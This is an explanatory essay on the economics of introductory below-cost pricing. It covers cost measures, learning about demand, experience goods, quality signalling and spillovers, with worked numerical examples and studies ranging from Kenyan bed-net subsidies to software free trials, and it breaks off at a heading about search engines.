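# Why firms sell early products below cost: learning, public goods and subsidised access to AI

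## What it means to sell below cost, and when it can pay

Selling below cost means charging less for a product than it costs to supply. Firms do it mostly when a product or customer is new. Banks, for example, offer gifts to people who open an account (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007). AI companies sell flat monthly plans on which heavy users may use far more computing than they pay for. Full use of a $200 ChatGPT plan would cost as much as $14,000 at OpenAI's published price for metered access, according to calculations by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by TechSpot. Economists call a low launch price an introductory price when the seller sets it with the aim of gaining from later sales.

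Whether the seller really loses money depends on which cost one has in mind, and on what the sale brings in besides its price.

### Measures of cost

A hypothetical firm has paid 12 for tooling it cannot resell and spends 4 on materials and labour for each unit it makes.

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, excluding costs already sunk. Here it is 4. Average variable cost is all costs that vary with output, divided by output. It is also 4 here because every unit costs the same to make, but the two measures would differ if, for example, the last few units required overtime. Average total cost is fixed and variable costs combined, divided by output. If the firm sells 3 units, it spends 12 on tooling and 12 on materials and labour, so its average total cost is 8.

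A price of 7 is then above marginal cost and below average total cost. Each unit sells for 3 more than it costs to make, so the firm earns 9 towards a tooling bill of 12 and loses 3. If it refused to sell at that price, it would lose 12. Pricing below average total cost can therefore be ordinary behaviour that doesn't depend on future gains. The International Competition Network's *Unilateral Conduct Workbook* (2018), a manual for competition authorities, also makes this point. A price below average variable cost is harder to explain, since the firm could have saved money by not producing.

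Competition cases also involve two other measures. Average avoidable cost covers everything the firm could have avoided by not making a particular batch, including any fixed cost it took on for that batch. If the firm has to rent a second machine for 8 to go from 3 units to 7, the four extra units cost 16 in materials and labour plus 8 in rent, or 6 each. A price of 5 would cover their variable cost of 4 each but still lose money on them. Long-run average incremental cost also includes earlier costs, such as developing the product, but excludes costs the firm would bear even without that product. The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on dominant firms, gives the example of a shop that sells books and electronic devices. The shop would pay its managing director even if it didn't sell devices, so that salary is excluded, but the cost of the extra floor space and check-outs the devices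 require is included. For a firm with a single product, this measure is the same as average total cost.

None of these figures can be read directly from a firm's accounts. More costs count as variable over a longer period. Rent is fixed over a week, for example, but hardly any cost is fixed over ten years. The result also depends on which revenue is counted. A social media service that charges its users nothing may earn well above its costs once advertising revenue is included, and the European Commission accepts that it may be right to count both sides of such a business.

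### The pricing rule for a seller with a future

A price below marginal cost is the puzzling case, because the seller loses money on each additional unit. To see when that can pay, we can start with a seller who operates for only one period. Demand is q = 10 − p, so nobody buys at a price of 10 and each price cut of 1 sells one more unit. Each unit costs 4 to make. The cost of tooling doesn't affect the choice of price, because that money is already spent.

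The seller's profit is (p − 4)(10 − p), which is highest at a price of 7, with 3 units sold and a profit of 9. The standard textbook method gives the same answer using marginal revenue, which is what one more sale adds to revenue after allowing for the price cut that all the other buyers also get. With this demand, marginal revenue is 10 − 2q. A seller with no future sales to consider expands output until marginal revenue falls to the marginal cost of 4, which happens when q is 3.

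Now let each early sale also bring in some profit later. Its future value, v, is the present value of that extra profit: if a sale today leads to a profit of 10 next year, and the seller counts next year's money at 80 per cent of today's, then v is 8. What matters is the difference the sale makes, that is, later profit with the sale minus later profit without it. The seller now gains p − 4 + v on each unit, exactly as if the unit cost 4 − v to make. The rule becomes:

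**marginal revenue = marginal cost − future value of a sale**

When v is 8, the seller expands until 10 − 2q equals −4, which gives 7 units at a price of 3. It loses 1 on each unit, for an early loss of 7, but earns later profits worth 7 × 8 = 56, so its total gain is 49. At a price of 7, it would have earned 9 at once and 24 later, or 33 in total. Cutting the price from 7 to 3 costs the seller 16 today, because a profit of 9 becomes a loss of 7, but the four extra customers bring in 32 later.

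This example takes the future value, 8, as given. In a real market that value depends on what rivals will do, which in turn depends on what they expect. In *The Economics of Predation*, Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014) derived the rule for two firms that compete over an unlimited number of periods and may enter or leave the market. Their rule has the same structure, but it splits the future value into what a firm gains by improving its own position and what it gains by holding back its rival.

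Any positive future value pushes *marginal revenue* below marginal cost and makes the seller charge less than it otherwise would, but the price itself may stay well above cost. With this demand curve the best price is 7 − v/2, so it drops below 4 only if a sale's future value exceeds 6, which is the gap between the most that any buyer would pay, 10, and the cost of 4. (For a demand curve of another shape, the threshold is the quantity that would sell at a price equal to cost, divided by the number of extra sales that a price cut of 1 brings in at that point. Here that is 6 divided by 1.) A seller with few competitors and keen buyers has a large margin to give up before it starts making losses. Selling below cost therefore makes sense only if the future value of early customers is large compared with the margin the seller could have earned on them.

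### What competition does to the price

Competition removes that margin, and with it most of the threshold. Suppose several sellers offer the same product at the same cost of 4, each early sale has a future value of 3 to whoever makes it, and buyers go to the cheapest. A seller charging 5 gains 1 now and 3 later from each customer, so a rival would do better to charge 4.90 and take those customers. The same reasoning applies at 4.90, and sellers keep undercutting each other until a sale brings in nothing overall. This happens at a price of 1, which is cost minus future value. A single seller in the same position would charge 5.50.

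| Future value of a sale | Single seller's best price | Units it sells | Its early profit | Its total gain | Price among identical competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.50 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 20.25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 36 | −2 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | −7 | 49 | −4 |

Among identical competitors, then, any future value is enough to bring the price below cost. Farrell and Klemperer show this with two firms, two periods and one buyer who would bear a switching cost s to change supplier. In the second period, the buyer's current supplier can charge just under s more than cost, because moving to a rival that sells at cost would save the buyer less than s. That later margin is the future value of the first sale, and the firms compete for it by cutting the first-period price to cost minus s. Farrell and Klemperer write that there is "nothing predatory" about such prices.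 Over the two periods, the buyer pays exactly what the two units cost.

High profits in a mature market are weak evidence that sellers did well overall, because they may be the return on early losses. *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry* (Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy, 1997) finds this pattern where costs fall with experience and firms can enter freely. Mature firms earn a return on what they have learned, but a firm's total profit over its lifetime is zero.

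The negative prices in the table point to one limit of this argument. A firm that pays people to take its product will attract people who want the payment and will never buy again. Those customers have no future value to the firm, so they give it no reason to set a low price. Farrell and Klemperer raise this problem, and add that firms may spend their expected profits on advertising and marketing instead of passing them on as better deals. In one of the outcomes that Besanko and colleagues computed, two new firms both launch at a price of −34.78. Their model has a single buyer in each period who takes a single unit, so it leaves out people who would come only for the payment. Launch prices of zero are fairly common in practice, but prices far below zero are probably best read as a sign of how strong the incentive can be in theory.

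### Where the future value comes from

An early sale can be worth more to the seller than its price. By selling at a low price, the seller can learn how many people want the product and what they would pay for it. A buyer who uses the product and finds it good may pay more next time or recommend it to others. Producing more can also lower the cost of each later unit. *The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models this effect by making a firm's unit cost depend on its accumulated output. A customer who has put money, time or data into one supplier's product will find it hard to leave. Winning a sale also keeps it from a rival, which may weaken the rival or drive it out of the market.

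The pricing rule treats all of these alike, since the seller gains 8 in each case. They are very different for everyone else. A fall in production cost saves real resources, whereas the extra profit from a tied-in customer is money that customer pays.

### Subsidies, public goods and spillovers

When a unit sells for less than it costs, someone other than the buyer covers the difference, which is called a subsidy. If the seller covers it, the subsidy is private. A subsidy doesn't make a product a public good, meaning something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that others are hard to exclude from. A printer sold at a loss is not a public good, because while it sits on one desk it isn't available on another, and the shop can turn away anyone who doesn't pay.

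If early sales of a new kind of product go well, other firms can see that for free. This is a spillover, a benefit of one party's activity that goes to others who did not pay for it. Not all knowledge from early sales spills over. Any number of analysts can use a firm's sales records without using them up, but the firm can keep the records to itself, so they lack one of the two properties of a public good.

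Spillovers raise the seller's best price, because the seller counts only the part of the future value that it expects to keep. Suppose an early sale is still worth 8 to the industry, but half of that goes to rivals who learn the same lesson for free. The seller's v falls to 4, its best price rises to 5, and it no longer sells below cost. It sells 5 units instead of 7, although the lesson from each sale is worth as much to the industry as before.

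In the worked example with a future value of 8, the subsidy benefits buyers at once. Their total gain, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises from 4.5 at a price of 7 to 24.5 at a price of 3. At the lower price, some buyers take a unit that is worth less to them than the 4 it costs to make, but the resulting waste is only 0.5 in total.

In *How Efficient Is Dynamic Competition?*, Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2019) tried to estimate how large such losses generally are. They modelled a market with two firms whose costs fall with experience, and compared it with one run by an ideal planner who controls prices, entry and exit. In more than 65 per cent of the combinations of assumptions they tried, the market lost less than a tenth of the maximum value the industry could have created. When they removed the firms' incentive to invest through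 low prices, the loss grew in more than 80 per cent of cases. Part of the intuition is that firms competing through price cuts transfer money to consumers, whereas money spent on lobbying is of no use to anyone else. These results are fairly favourable to selling below cost, but each buyer in the model purchases only once, so the model does not account for customers becoming locked in.

Who pays for a below-cost sale depends on where the later profit comes from. If it comes from cheaper production, possibly nobody pays. If it comes from customers who have become tied in, they pay, and it matters whether they are the same people who got the low price. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, describes a printer that is sold below cost and takes expensive ink. The household that saved on the printer pays for it later through the ink, so the subsidy works more like a loan.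 It also distorts choices, because people buy a fancier printer than they need and then print too little. Where early and late buyers are different people, the late ones pay for a discount they did not get. If the later profits never arrive, the seller's investors bear the whole loss.

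## Setting a low price to find out what demand is

A firm launching a new product rarely knows how many people want it or what they would pay. It learns more from watching what people do when they see a price than from a survey, so each price it charges brings in information as well as money. The myopic price is the one that would earn the most today, given what the seller currently believes. A seller experiments when it moves away from the myopic price to get sales figures that will help it set better prices later.

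In the basic pricing rule, each extra sale added to later profit. Here, later profit comes from what the seller learns about demand by setting a price, and it can learn a great deal from a price at which nobody buys. So it isn't obvious that a seller who wants to learn should start low.

### The two-armed bandit

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a seller choosing between two prices to a gambler at a slot machine with two arms, each paying out at unknown odds. ("One-armed bandit" is old slang for a slot machine.) The gambler learns about an arm's odds only by pulling it, and each pull uses a turn that could have gone to the other arm.

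Suppose a shopkeeper sells something that costs nothing to supply. She knows from long experience that half of visitors buy at a price of 5, which brings in 2.50 per visitor. She has never charged 8, but thinks that either 40 per cent of visitors would buy at that price, bringing in 3.20 per visitor, or only 20 per cent would, bringing in 1.60. If the two are equally likely, the average is 2.40, slightly less than she earns at 5. A patient seller tries 8 anyway, because she can keep charging it if 40 per cent buy and return to 5 if only 20 per cent do.

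Now suppose the first five visitors all refuse. This would happen about 33 per cent of the time if 8 were a bad price and about 8 per cent of the time if it were a good one, so the seller's confidence in 8 drops from 50 per cent to 19. Unless the seller is very patient, it returns to 5. It then gets no more evidence about 8, so its opinion of that price never changes. If 8 was the better price, the seller charges the wrong price permanently. Rothschild showed that this can happen even to a seller who follows the best possible plan. More tests would reduce the risk, but each one costs money, and at some point another isn't worth it.

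In this example, selling at one price teaches the seller nothing about demand at another. In real markets, a seller who does well at a price of 5 also learns something about demand at 6. The next example shows that the problem remains even then.

### Two demand curves that cross

A seller knows that demand is either q = 10 − p or q = 7 − 0.5p, and thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first. Demand is more sensitive to price on the first curve. The table shows what the seller would sell at four prices and its expected profit if each unit costs nothing to supply and if each unit costs 4.

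| Price | Sales if q = 10 − p | Sales if q = 7 − 0.5p | Expected profit, unit cost 0 | Expected profit, unit cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 13.33 | −13.33 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 21.33 | 10.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 13.33 | 8 |

At a price of 6, the seller sells 4 units on either demand curve, so it can't learn which curve is true however long it keeps that price. At prices of 2 and 10, the curves differ by 2 units, so those prices are equally informative.

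For the product with no unit cost, the myopic price is exactly 6, the only price at which sales don't show which demand curve is correct. The best price is 5 on the first curve and 7 on the second, so the seller knows that 6 is wrong but not whether to raise or lower it. If sales also vary by chance, and the seller can only notice a gap of at least 2 units, charging 2 or 10 for one period would identify the curve but reduce expected profit by 10.67. Knowing the curve would then add 0.67 to expected profit in every later period. A seller who values each period's money at 90 per cent of the previous period's would value those gains at 6 in total, so it would not run the test. At 95 per cent, the gains would be worth 12.67, enough to justify the test.

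Testing the low price would cost this seller the same as testing the high one, and the seller would learn just as much about demand from either. Wanting to learn is therefore no reason to choose the low price, whether or not the test is worth running.

With a unit cost of 4, the seller clearly does better to test the high price. The myopic price is now 8. Testing at 10 lowers expected profit from 10.67 to 8, while testing at 2 produces an expected loss of 13.33. The low test gives up nine times as much expected profit for the same information, because the seller loses money on every unit and sells many of them. Below-cost prices generally have this disadvantage as a way to learn about demand.

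Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied the crossing problem for a seller who meets customers one at a time. After each customer, the seller updates its beliefs and charges the next one the myopic price, which is close to what many companies with pricing software do. In their main example, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the curves cross at a price of 1. If the seller starts out thinking the two curves equally likely and the second is true, its price always drifts towards 1 and it never learns which curve is true. If the first is true, their formula implies that this happens half of the time. The result depends on the shape of demand, and in another example with S-shaped curves, the myopic price jumps over the crossing point and the seller learns quickly without trying to.

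Their remedy is to charge a test price whenever the seller's beliefs come close to the point where learning stops. They simulated this 100,000 times and measured the loss from not knowing demand in terms of the profit a fully informed seller expects from one customer. Over 2,000 customers, the loss was about 4 customers' worth of profit with a low test price of 0.50 and about 5 with a high test price of 1.50. It was 144 when the "test" was at the crossing price, from which the seller learns nothing. Testing therefore matters far more than whether the test price is high or low. Their seller has no unit cost, however, and the table shows that a unit cost favours the high test.

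### When experimenting is worth it at all

*Monopoly Experimentation* (Mirman, Samuelson and Urbano, 1993) shows that a firm that sets its output may either raise or cut it to learn about demand, and works out the conditions for each. According to an earlier version of the paper (Urbano Salvador, Samuelson and Mirman, 1990), a firm will experiment in either direction only if the experiment is informative and the information is valuable.

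Each requirement can fail without the other. Suppose demand is either q = 10 − p or half of that at every price. The seller can easily tell which is true, but with a unit cost of 4 its best price is 7 in both cases, so knowing doesn't help it set the price. Now suppose demand is either q = 10 − p or q = 8 − p. The best price is 7 in the first case and 6 in the second, so knowing which is true is useful. But the curves are 2 units apart at every price where both have buyers, so the seller would learn no more at any other price than at its myopic price, and it has no reason to experiment.

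In some markets, only a high price is informative. Loginova and Taylor's *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (2006) sets out a simple version of Rothschild's problem, in which a buyer values the product at either a high or a low amount and the seller doesn't know how common the high valuation is. For example, the two amounts might be 100 and 54, and the seller might start out believing that any share of high-value buyers, from none to all, is equally likely. A price of 54 always sells, so the seller learns nothing from it. A price of 100 has an even chance of selling, which gives an expected revenue of 50.

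A seller with one customer should charge 54. With two customers in a row, it does better to experiment with an introductory price of 100, even though that is too high to earn the most from the first customer alone. If the first customer buys, the seller puts the chance that the next one will pay 100 at two in three and charges 100 again. If the first customer refuses, it charges the second 54. This earns 110.33 on average, against 108 from charging both customers 54.

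Loginova and Taylor mainly study a seller that sells twice to the same buyer. A buyer who pays 100 today shows the seller that it may be worth charging 100 tomorrow, so some buyers who would otherwise have paid will refuse. The seller then learns much less about demand from its sales, and it usually does best to set a first price that reveals nothing. In one possible outcome, it may even charge less than the lowest value the buyer could place on the product, to stop buyers with low valuations from revealing them by refusing. An observer might mistake that low launch price for an experiment, although its purpose is to avoid learning. The problem matters most when a firm sells repeatedly to a few large customers and can set a separate price for each, while a shop with thousands of anonymous customers can ignore it.

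### Starting low out of caution

A seller that starts with a low price and raises it as it learns may be trying to guarantee a profit rather than to experiment. Malladi (2025), in *Guarantees in Price Experimentation*, considered a firm that knows only a minimum level of sales at one price and some limits on how strongly customers react to price changes. The firm wants the highest profit it can be sure of, whatever demand turns out to be. Malladi proved that it should always price as if customers were as sensitive to price as they could be, given its latest sales.

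For example, suppose supplying the product costs nothing, and the firm knows it can sell at least 5 units at a price of 5. It also knows that each price increase of 1 will lose it between half a unit and one unit of sales. It assumes the worst case and charges 5. Demand is actually q = 9.5 − 0.5p, so it sells 7 units. Still assuming that each further increase of 1 would lose a whole unit, it raises the price to 6 and sells 6.5. It then moves to 6.25, and its price rises gradually towards 6.33. A firm that knew its demand would charge 9.50. At a price of 6.33, the cautious firm earns 89 per cent of that firm's profit, the lowest share that Malladi's formula allows for these limits on lost sales.

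The firm chooses the safest price for each period alone, so it never gives up guaranteed profit in order to learn, and the information it gains is a by-product. Its prices and profits rise together, although its costs and customers haven't changed. A rising price after launch is therefore weak evidence that the seller was experimenting.

### What makes a low price more informative

The argument changes if the seller learns from the units it sells. Returns, complaints, repeat purchases and unexpected uses come only from people who have bought the product. Likewise, a company that runs an AI model sees only the requests people make. Bonatti's *Menu Pricing and Learning* (2008) models a similar case, in which the market learns about a product's quality faster when more of it sells. The firm starts with lower prices and sells more than would maximise its current profit, as an investment in information.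 Each sale therefore has a future value, as in the basic pricing rule. Since a firm probably learns less from its thousandth customer than from its tenth, this reason for a low price should weaken as sales accumulate.

A low price can also reveal customers whom a high price would keep away. The earlier seller, with a unit cost of 4 and known demand of q = 10 − p, charges 7 and earns 9. Suppose there may be another 10 people who have found a use for the product that is worth 5 to them. The seller would never discover them at 7. At 5, it sells 5 units and earns 5 if they don't exist, and sells 15 units and earns 15 if they do. If it thinks the chance that they exist is one in ten, trying a price of 5 for one period raises its expected total profit as long as more than five periods of sales will follow. The case for a low price is strong here because the seller is uncertain only about demand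 below its current price. But 5 is still above cost. To justify a price below 4, these people would have to be worth more to the seller later than they pay at first, for instance because the product will become cheaper to make.

Some effects are too small to detect until many people use the product. If each user makes a service slightly more attractive to others, a seller with only a few users can't tell whether the effect exists.

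### Platforms that don't know how much each side values the other

*Experimentation in Two-Sided Markets* (Peitz, Rady and Trepper, 2015) models this last case. A platform is a business that brings two groups together, such as a magazine with readers and advertisers or a trade fair with visitors and exhibitors. It charges each group a fee to take part. The number of people who join from one group depends on how much they value the platform for its own sake, the fee, and the number who join from the other group multiplied by a factor for how much the first group cares about the second. The platform knows everything except these factors, which can take one of two sets of values. It observes how many people join, which also varies randomly, and adjusts its fees as it learns.

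In one example, a magazine's readers don't care about advertisements. With readers and advertisers counted in thousands, the number of readers is 10 minus the magazine's price. The number of advertisers is 10 minus the advertising fee, plus the number of readers times a factor. The publisher has no costs and thinks the factor is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. A myopic publisher, which maximises only its current expected profit, charges readers 3.75 and advertisers 6.25. It then has 6.25 readers and either 5 or 7.5 advertisers, so the two possible numbers of advertisers differ by 2.5.

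To learn faster, the publisher needs more readers, because they widen the gap between the two possible numbers of advertisers. Changing the advertising fee doesn't widen it, since both numbers move by the same amount. If the publisher cuts the price of the magazine to 2, it gets 8 readers and the gap grows to 3.2. Peitz and colleagues measure information by the square of the gap, so this is 64 per cent more information. The extra readers also make advertising space more valuable, which raises the publisher's best advertising fee to 6.60. Its expected revenue falls from 62.5 to 59.56, so the extra information costs it about 5 per cent of current revenue.

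Peitz and colleagues show that when only one group cares about the other, the platform always cuts the fee for the group that attracts the other and raises the other group's fee. If the two groups care about each other to nearly the same degree, the platform cuts both fees. If they care to exactly the same degree, its best fees don't depend on how strong the effect is, and it doesn't experiment. It also doesn't experiment if it is unsure only how much people value the platform for its own sake, because it would learn equally fast at any fees. Each of these last two cases fails one of the two requirements from *Monopoly experimentation*.

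Unlike Rothschild's shop, this platform always learns the truth eventually. It would learn nothing only if it set a fee at which nobody is expected to join, and it would never do that because such a fee brings in no revenue.

Platforms often also start with low prices to attract enough users to get going. Peitz and colleagues deliberately excluded this motive by letting people join or leave freely in every period, so the discount in their model is due to learning alone. But that discount is relative to the myopic fee and may not bring the price below cost, and the platform has no competitors. Fishman and Gandal (1992), in *Experimentation in a Duopoly*, found that a firm with a rival faces strategic costs of experimenting that a monopolist doesn't.

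### Evidence from cereals, factories and power stations

A firm that launches a product at a low price and later raises it may have been learning about demand, or it may have already known demand and been building a customer base. To tell these apart, we need to know what the firm was unsure of and what its early sales changed.

Breakfast cereals are a good case for studying how firms learn about demand, because manufacturers launch and withdraw many of them. In *An Empirical Model of Optimal Dynamic Product Launch and Exit*, Hitsch (2006) modelled an American cereal maker that starts with a rough idea of a new product's profitability and revises it as sales come in. According to Hitsch's appendix to the study (2005), the data are quarterly supermarket sales from 1988 to 1992, in 47 cities at first and 65 by the end, and national advertising spending. The appendix marks ten of the cereals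 as new, and the manufacturers later scrapped at least seven.

Hitsch found that this high failure rate is to be expected from firms that act sensibly. The more uncertain a firm is, the more of its ideas it should launch, including some that it expects to lose money, because it can withdraw the ones that fail. Suppose a cereal has an 80 per cent chance of losing 10 a year and a 20 per cent chance of earning 30. On average it loses 2 a year. But if the firm withdraws failures after one year, it loses an average of 2 in the first year and earns an average of 6 in each later year.

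This is good evidence that launches can be worth their cost as a way of learning about demand, but it isn't evidence about low prices. The firm in the model decides how much to advertise and when to withdraw the product, but doesn't choose its price as part of the experiment. The data also leave out manufacturers' coupons, where one might expect to find a launch discount. Firms may instead launch products often because consumers like novelty, an explanation Hitsch had built into the model in a dissertation, *Essays on the economics and marketing of new products* (2001).

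*The Slow Growth of New Plants* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2016) studies American factories that make fairly uniform goods such as concrete. New factories are much smaller than established ones and take many years to catch up. They are smaller because they face weaker demand, even though they tend to charge slightly less, and not because they are less efficient. The study fitted a model in which a factory's demand can grow with its age or with its past sales, and past sales mattered more. A new factory therefore has a reason to price low even if it knows its demand exactly, because selling more now raises demand later. I would have expected concrete customers to just buy the cheapest, so I find it striking that a customer base matters there. The study is evidence for pricing low to build a customer base, but provides little evidence about sellers learning what demand is.

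*Just Starting Out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2018) studies a market with almost no customer base to build. Britain's electricity grid pays power stations to stand ready to change their output at short notice, to keep the supply's frequency stable. A new market for this service opened in 2005, with the grid operator as the only buyer, and the study followed it for six years. At first the power companies knew little about demand or how their rivals would bid. Models in which firms learn from past results predicted their early bids better than a model in which every firm already understands the market. This is the clearest evidence of learning in the three studies, although the firms were learning about each other as well as about demand. Their prices rose at first, then fell as the companies competed, and only later became stable, rather than starting low and settling higher.

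## Low first prices so that buyers can learn what a product is worth

An experience good is a product, such as a medicine, a restaurant meal or a piece of software, whose worth a buyer learns only by using it. The economist Phillip Nelson introduced the idea in 1970.

Suppose a product costs 4 a month to supply and is worth 9 a month to a customer, but she suspects it is worth only 3. She won't pay more than 3 for the first month. If the seller charges 3, it loses 1, but she learns what the product is worth to her and will then pay up to 9. The seller can earn up to 5 in every later month, and this profit is the future value of the first sale. Advertising is a poor substitute for the discount, because any seller can claim that its product is worth 9.

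### Buyers who underrate or overrate a product

In *Optimal Pricing of Experience Goods*, Shapiro (1983) studied how a single seller should change its price over time when buyers misjudge quality at first and correct the mistake by using the product. If buyers underrate the product, the seller does best with a low introductory price followed by a higher regular one. If they overrate it, the seller does best to start with a high price, lower it gradually, then raise it to a final level.

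The last step is less strange than it sounds. Suppose 10 keen customers think a product is worth 12 a month to them, and 50 casual customers think it is worth 7. It is really worth 10 to the keen ones and 3 to the casual ones, and it costs 4 to supply. In the first month the seller charges 12, sells only to the keen customers and earns 80. In the second it charges 7, which also brings in the casual customers, and earns 180. By the third month everyone knows the truth. The casual customers would now pay less than the product costs, so the seller goes back up to 10 and earns 60 a month from the keen ones. (This works only if the keen customers don't hold out for the price cut.)

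Shapiro found that overrating a product has no long-run effects, while underrating it makes people worse off in both the short and the long run. This is probably because people who overrate a product try it and learn what it is worth, while some who underrate it never try it.

### Low prices as a signal of quality

Buyers might also learn from the low price itself, reasoning that only the seller of a good product could afford to launch it so cheaply. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) built a model in which both price and advertising can signal quality in this way. The model depends on repeat business. Better products win more repeat sales in it, so their makers gain more from an initial sale, as Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008) explain in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice When Price and Advertising Signal Product Quality*.

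Suppose a good product and a bad one both cost 4 to supply, and buyers can't tell them apart. Someone who buys the good product comes back and brings in a later profit of 5, while someone who buys the bad one never returns. At a launch price of 6, both sellers make money, so buyers can't tell from the price which product is good. At 3.90, both sellers lose 0.10 on the first sale, but only the seller of the good product earns it back later. Buyers who see a price of 3.90 can conclude that the product is good. They would then be willing to pay more, but if the seller of the good product charged more than 4 at launch, the seller of the bad one could profitably copy the price.

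The signal costs more if the bad product is cheaper to make. If the bad product costs only 1 to make, the seller of the good product has to launch just below 1 and lose a little over 3 on each sale. The loss is worth taking if the later profit is 5, but not if it is 2.

Buyers may also take a low first price as a sign that the firm has low costs and will probably be cheap next time too. Bagwell (1987) considered this inference in *Introductory Price as a Signal of Cost in a Model of Repeat Business*, where buyers must spend time or money to find out what a firm currently charges.

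Dawar and Sarvary (1997), in *The Signaling Impact of Low Introductory Price on Perceived Quality and Trial*, tested how people respond to low introductory prices. Participants' intentions to buy matched the theory, but their judgements of quality did not. This is a difficulty for the theory, in which a low price wins customers by changing what they think of the product's quality.

### Mass markets and niche markets

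People may also be right about a product on average without knowing whether it will suit them. Bergemann and Välimäki (2006), in *Dynamic Pricing of New Experience Goods*, found that a single seller facing such buyers lowers its price over time in a mass market, but starts low and then raises it in a niche market.

If everyone had tried the product and knew what it was worth to them, the seller would choose the price that earned the most from these informed customers. The product has a mass market if people who had never tried it would also buy at that price, and a niche market if they would not.

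In a simple example, there are 100 customers, the unit cost is 4, and everyone understands the product fully after using it once. In both markets, 20 of the customers value the product at 10, but nobody knows in advance who they are.

| | Mass market | Niche market |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the other 80 customers | 7 | 2 |
| Average worth, which is also the first price | 7.60 | 3.60 |
| Profit in the first period | 360 | −40 |
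| Later price | 7 | 10 |
| Later customers | 100 | 20 |
| Profit in each later period | 300 | 120 |

In the mass market, everyone will pay 7.60 at first because they expect the product to be worth that much. Most then discover that it is worth only 7 to them, and the seller lowers its price to keep them. In the niche market, the seller's best price for informed customers is 10, which nobody would pay before trying the product. The seller therefore sells to all 100 customers at a loss to find the 20 who will pay 10 later. One later period is enough to recover the loss.

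In Bergemann and Välimäki's full model, buyers may take some time to learn, and they also value the chance of finding a product they will want to keep buying. The most that a person who hasn't yet learned the product's worth would pay is then:

**average worth + (rate of learning ÷ discount rate) × average later gain**

The later gain is the amount by which the product's worth exceeds the later price, or zero for people who won't buy at that price. Suppose the product's worth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, which gives the demand curve q = 10 − p used earlier. With a unit cost of 4, the seller charges informed customers 7. The average worth is 5, and the average later gain is 0.45. If users learn at a rate of 10 per cent a month and discount the future at 1 per cent a month, a new buyer would pay up to 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.50. This is more than 7, so the market is a mass market.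 If users learn at only 2 per cent a month, a new buyer would pay only up to 5.90, which makes it a niche market, so slow learning strengthens the case for a low launch price.

Such a seller may stop serving undecided buyers too early. Weng (2015), in *Dynamic pricing in the presence of individual learning*, gives the example of a new drug that works for only some patients. Patients who have tried it without success become more doubtful, so the seller has to lower the price to keep them trying. Once the drug has worked for one patient, the seller is tempted to raise the price to what that patient will pay, even though this drives away others it might still help.

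All of these sellers are monopolists. When rivals sell experience goods, they compete at launch for the later profits. Chen, Stanton and Thomas describe a case in which firms first price below marginal cost and their early losses equal their later profits, the same pattern that Farrell and Klemperer found for switching costs.

### Mosquito nets in Kenya

*Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas, 2014) reports an experiment that followed buyers from a first discount to a later purchase. In 2007, Dupas gave 1,120 households in western Kenya vouchers for a new kind of insecticide-treated bed net, more comfortable and longer-lasting than the nets they knew. She set each household's price at random, from zero to $3.80, about twice the daily wage for casual farm work.

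Almost every household offered a free net took it. About 70 per cent of households bought one when it was priced at $0.60, but only 7 per cent did at $3.80. Households that had paid less for their nets were no less likely to use them.

A year later, Dupas offered households in four of the six areas another net, at $2.30 for everyone. About 14 per cent of those who had originally faced a price above roughly $0.75 bought it, and the share was about 7 percentage points higher among those who had faced a lower price. This difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, but it probably understates what people learned, because most households with large discounts already had a new net that would last for years and so had less reason to buy another.

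To separate learning from other influences, Dupas fitted a model of the households' choices. She estimated that a year's experience with the net raised demand as much as a 30 per cent price cut would. For this estimate, she assumed that a second net is worth 85 per cent as much as the first. If the two are worth the same, the estimated effect of learning is much smaller.

Households also seem to have learned from their neighbours. A household was 22 percentage points more likely to buy its own first net if all of its neighbours in the study received a large discount than if none did. A year later, households with many subsidised neighbours were less likely to buy, although this estimate is imprecise. Dupas suggests that the nets had reduced malaria nearby, so people had less need to protect themselves. If so, the health benefit to the village would reduce a firm's later sales.

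Such a firm probably could not have recovered the cost of the discounts. The size of the discounts implies a full price of about $6.40, so even the second net, at $2.30, sold for little more than a third of the full price. Seven extra sales per hundred households at $2.30 would bring in about $16, before subtracting the cost of the nets. The experiment is evidence that a discount can raise later demand, but not that this is profitable.

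For some products, experience would lower demand. Dupas points out that water disinfectant makes water taste of chlorine, and that a bottle lasts only about a month, which gives a family little time to notice that its members are ill less often. People who get one free bottle may therefore learn about the taste but not the benefit.

### Software trials

A free trial is an introductory price of zero with a time limit. In *Design and Evaluation of Optimal Free Trials*, Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2021) analysed an experiment by a software firm that dominated its market. The firm randomly assigned 337,724 new users to a trial of 7, 14 or 30 days. Users learned the length only after they had started, so it could not affect their decision to start.

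Yoganarasimhan and colleagues report lower subscription rates for longer free trials, even though these give people more time to learn about the product. The rates were 15.36 per cent for 7-day trials, 14.96 per cent for 14-day trials and 14.67 per cent for 30-day trials. The gap between 7 and 30 days is small but statistically significant.

Learning seems to have mattered. Users with longer trials used the software more in total, and people who used it more were more likely to subscribe. This is also evidence against the worry that people finish their work during a long trial and then have no reason to pay. However, users with longer trials tended to leave the software unused for longer before the trial ended, and those who did so were less likely to subscribe. Beginners did better with short trials because they made little use of the extra days, while experienced users did better with long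 ones.

Every user in this experiment got a trial, so it can't show whether offering a trial is better than offering none. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues also describe a 1976 experiment in which a two-week free newspaper trial did not increase subscriptions, though the experiment was small and may have missed a modest effect.

### Paying people to try a search engine

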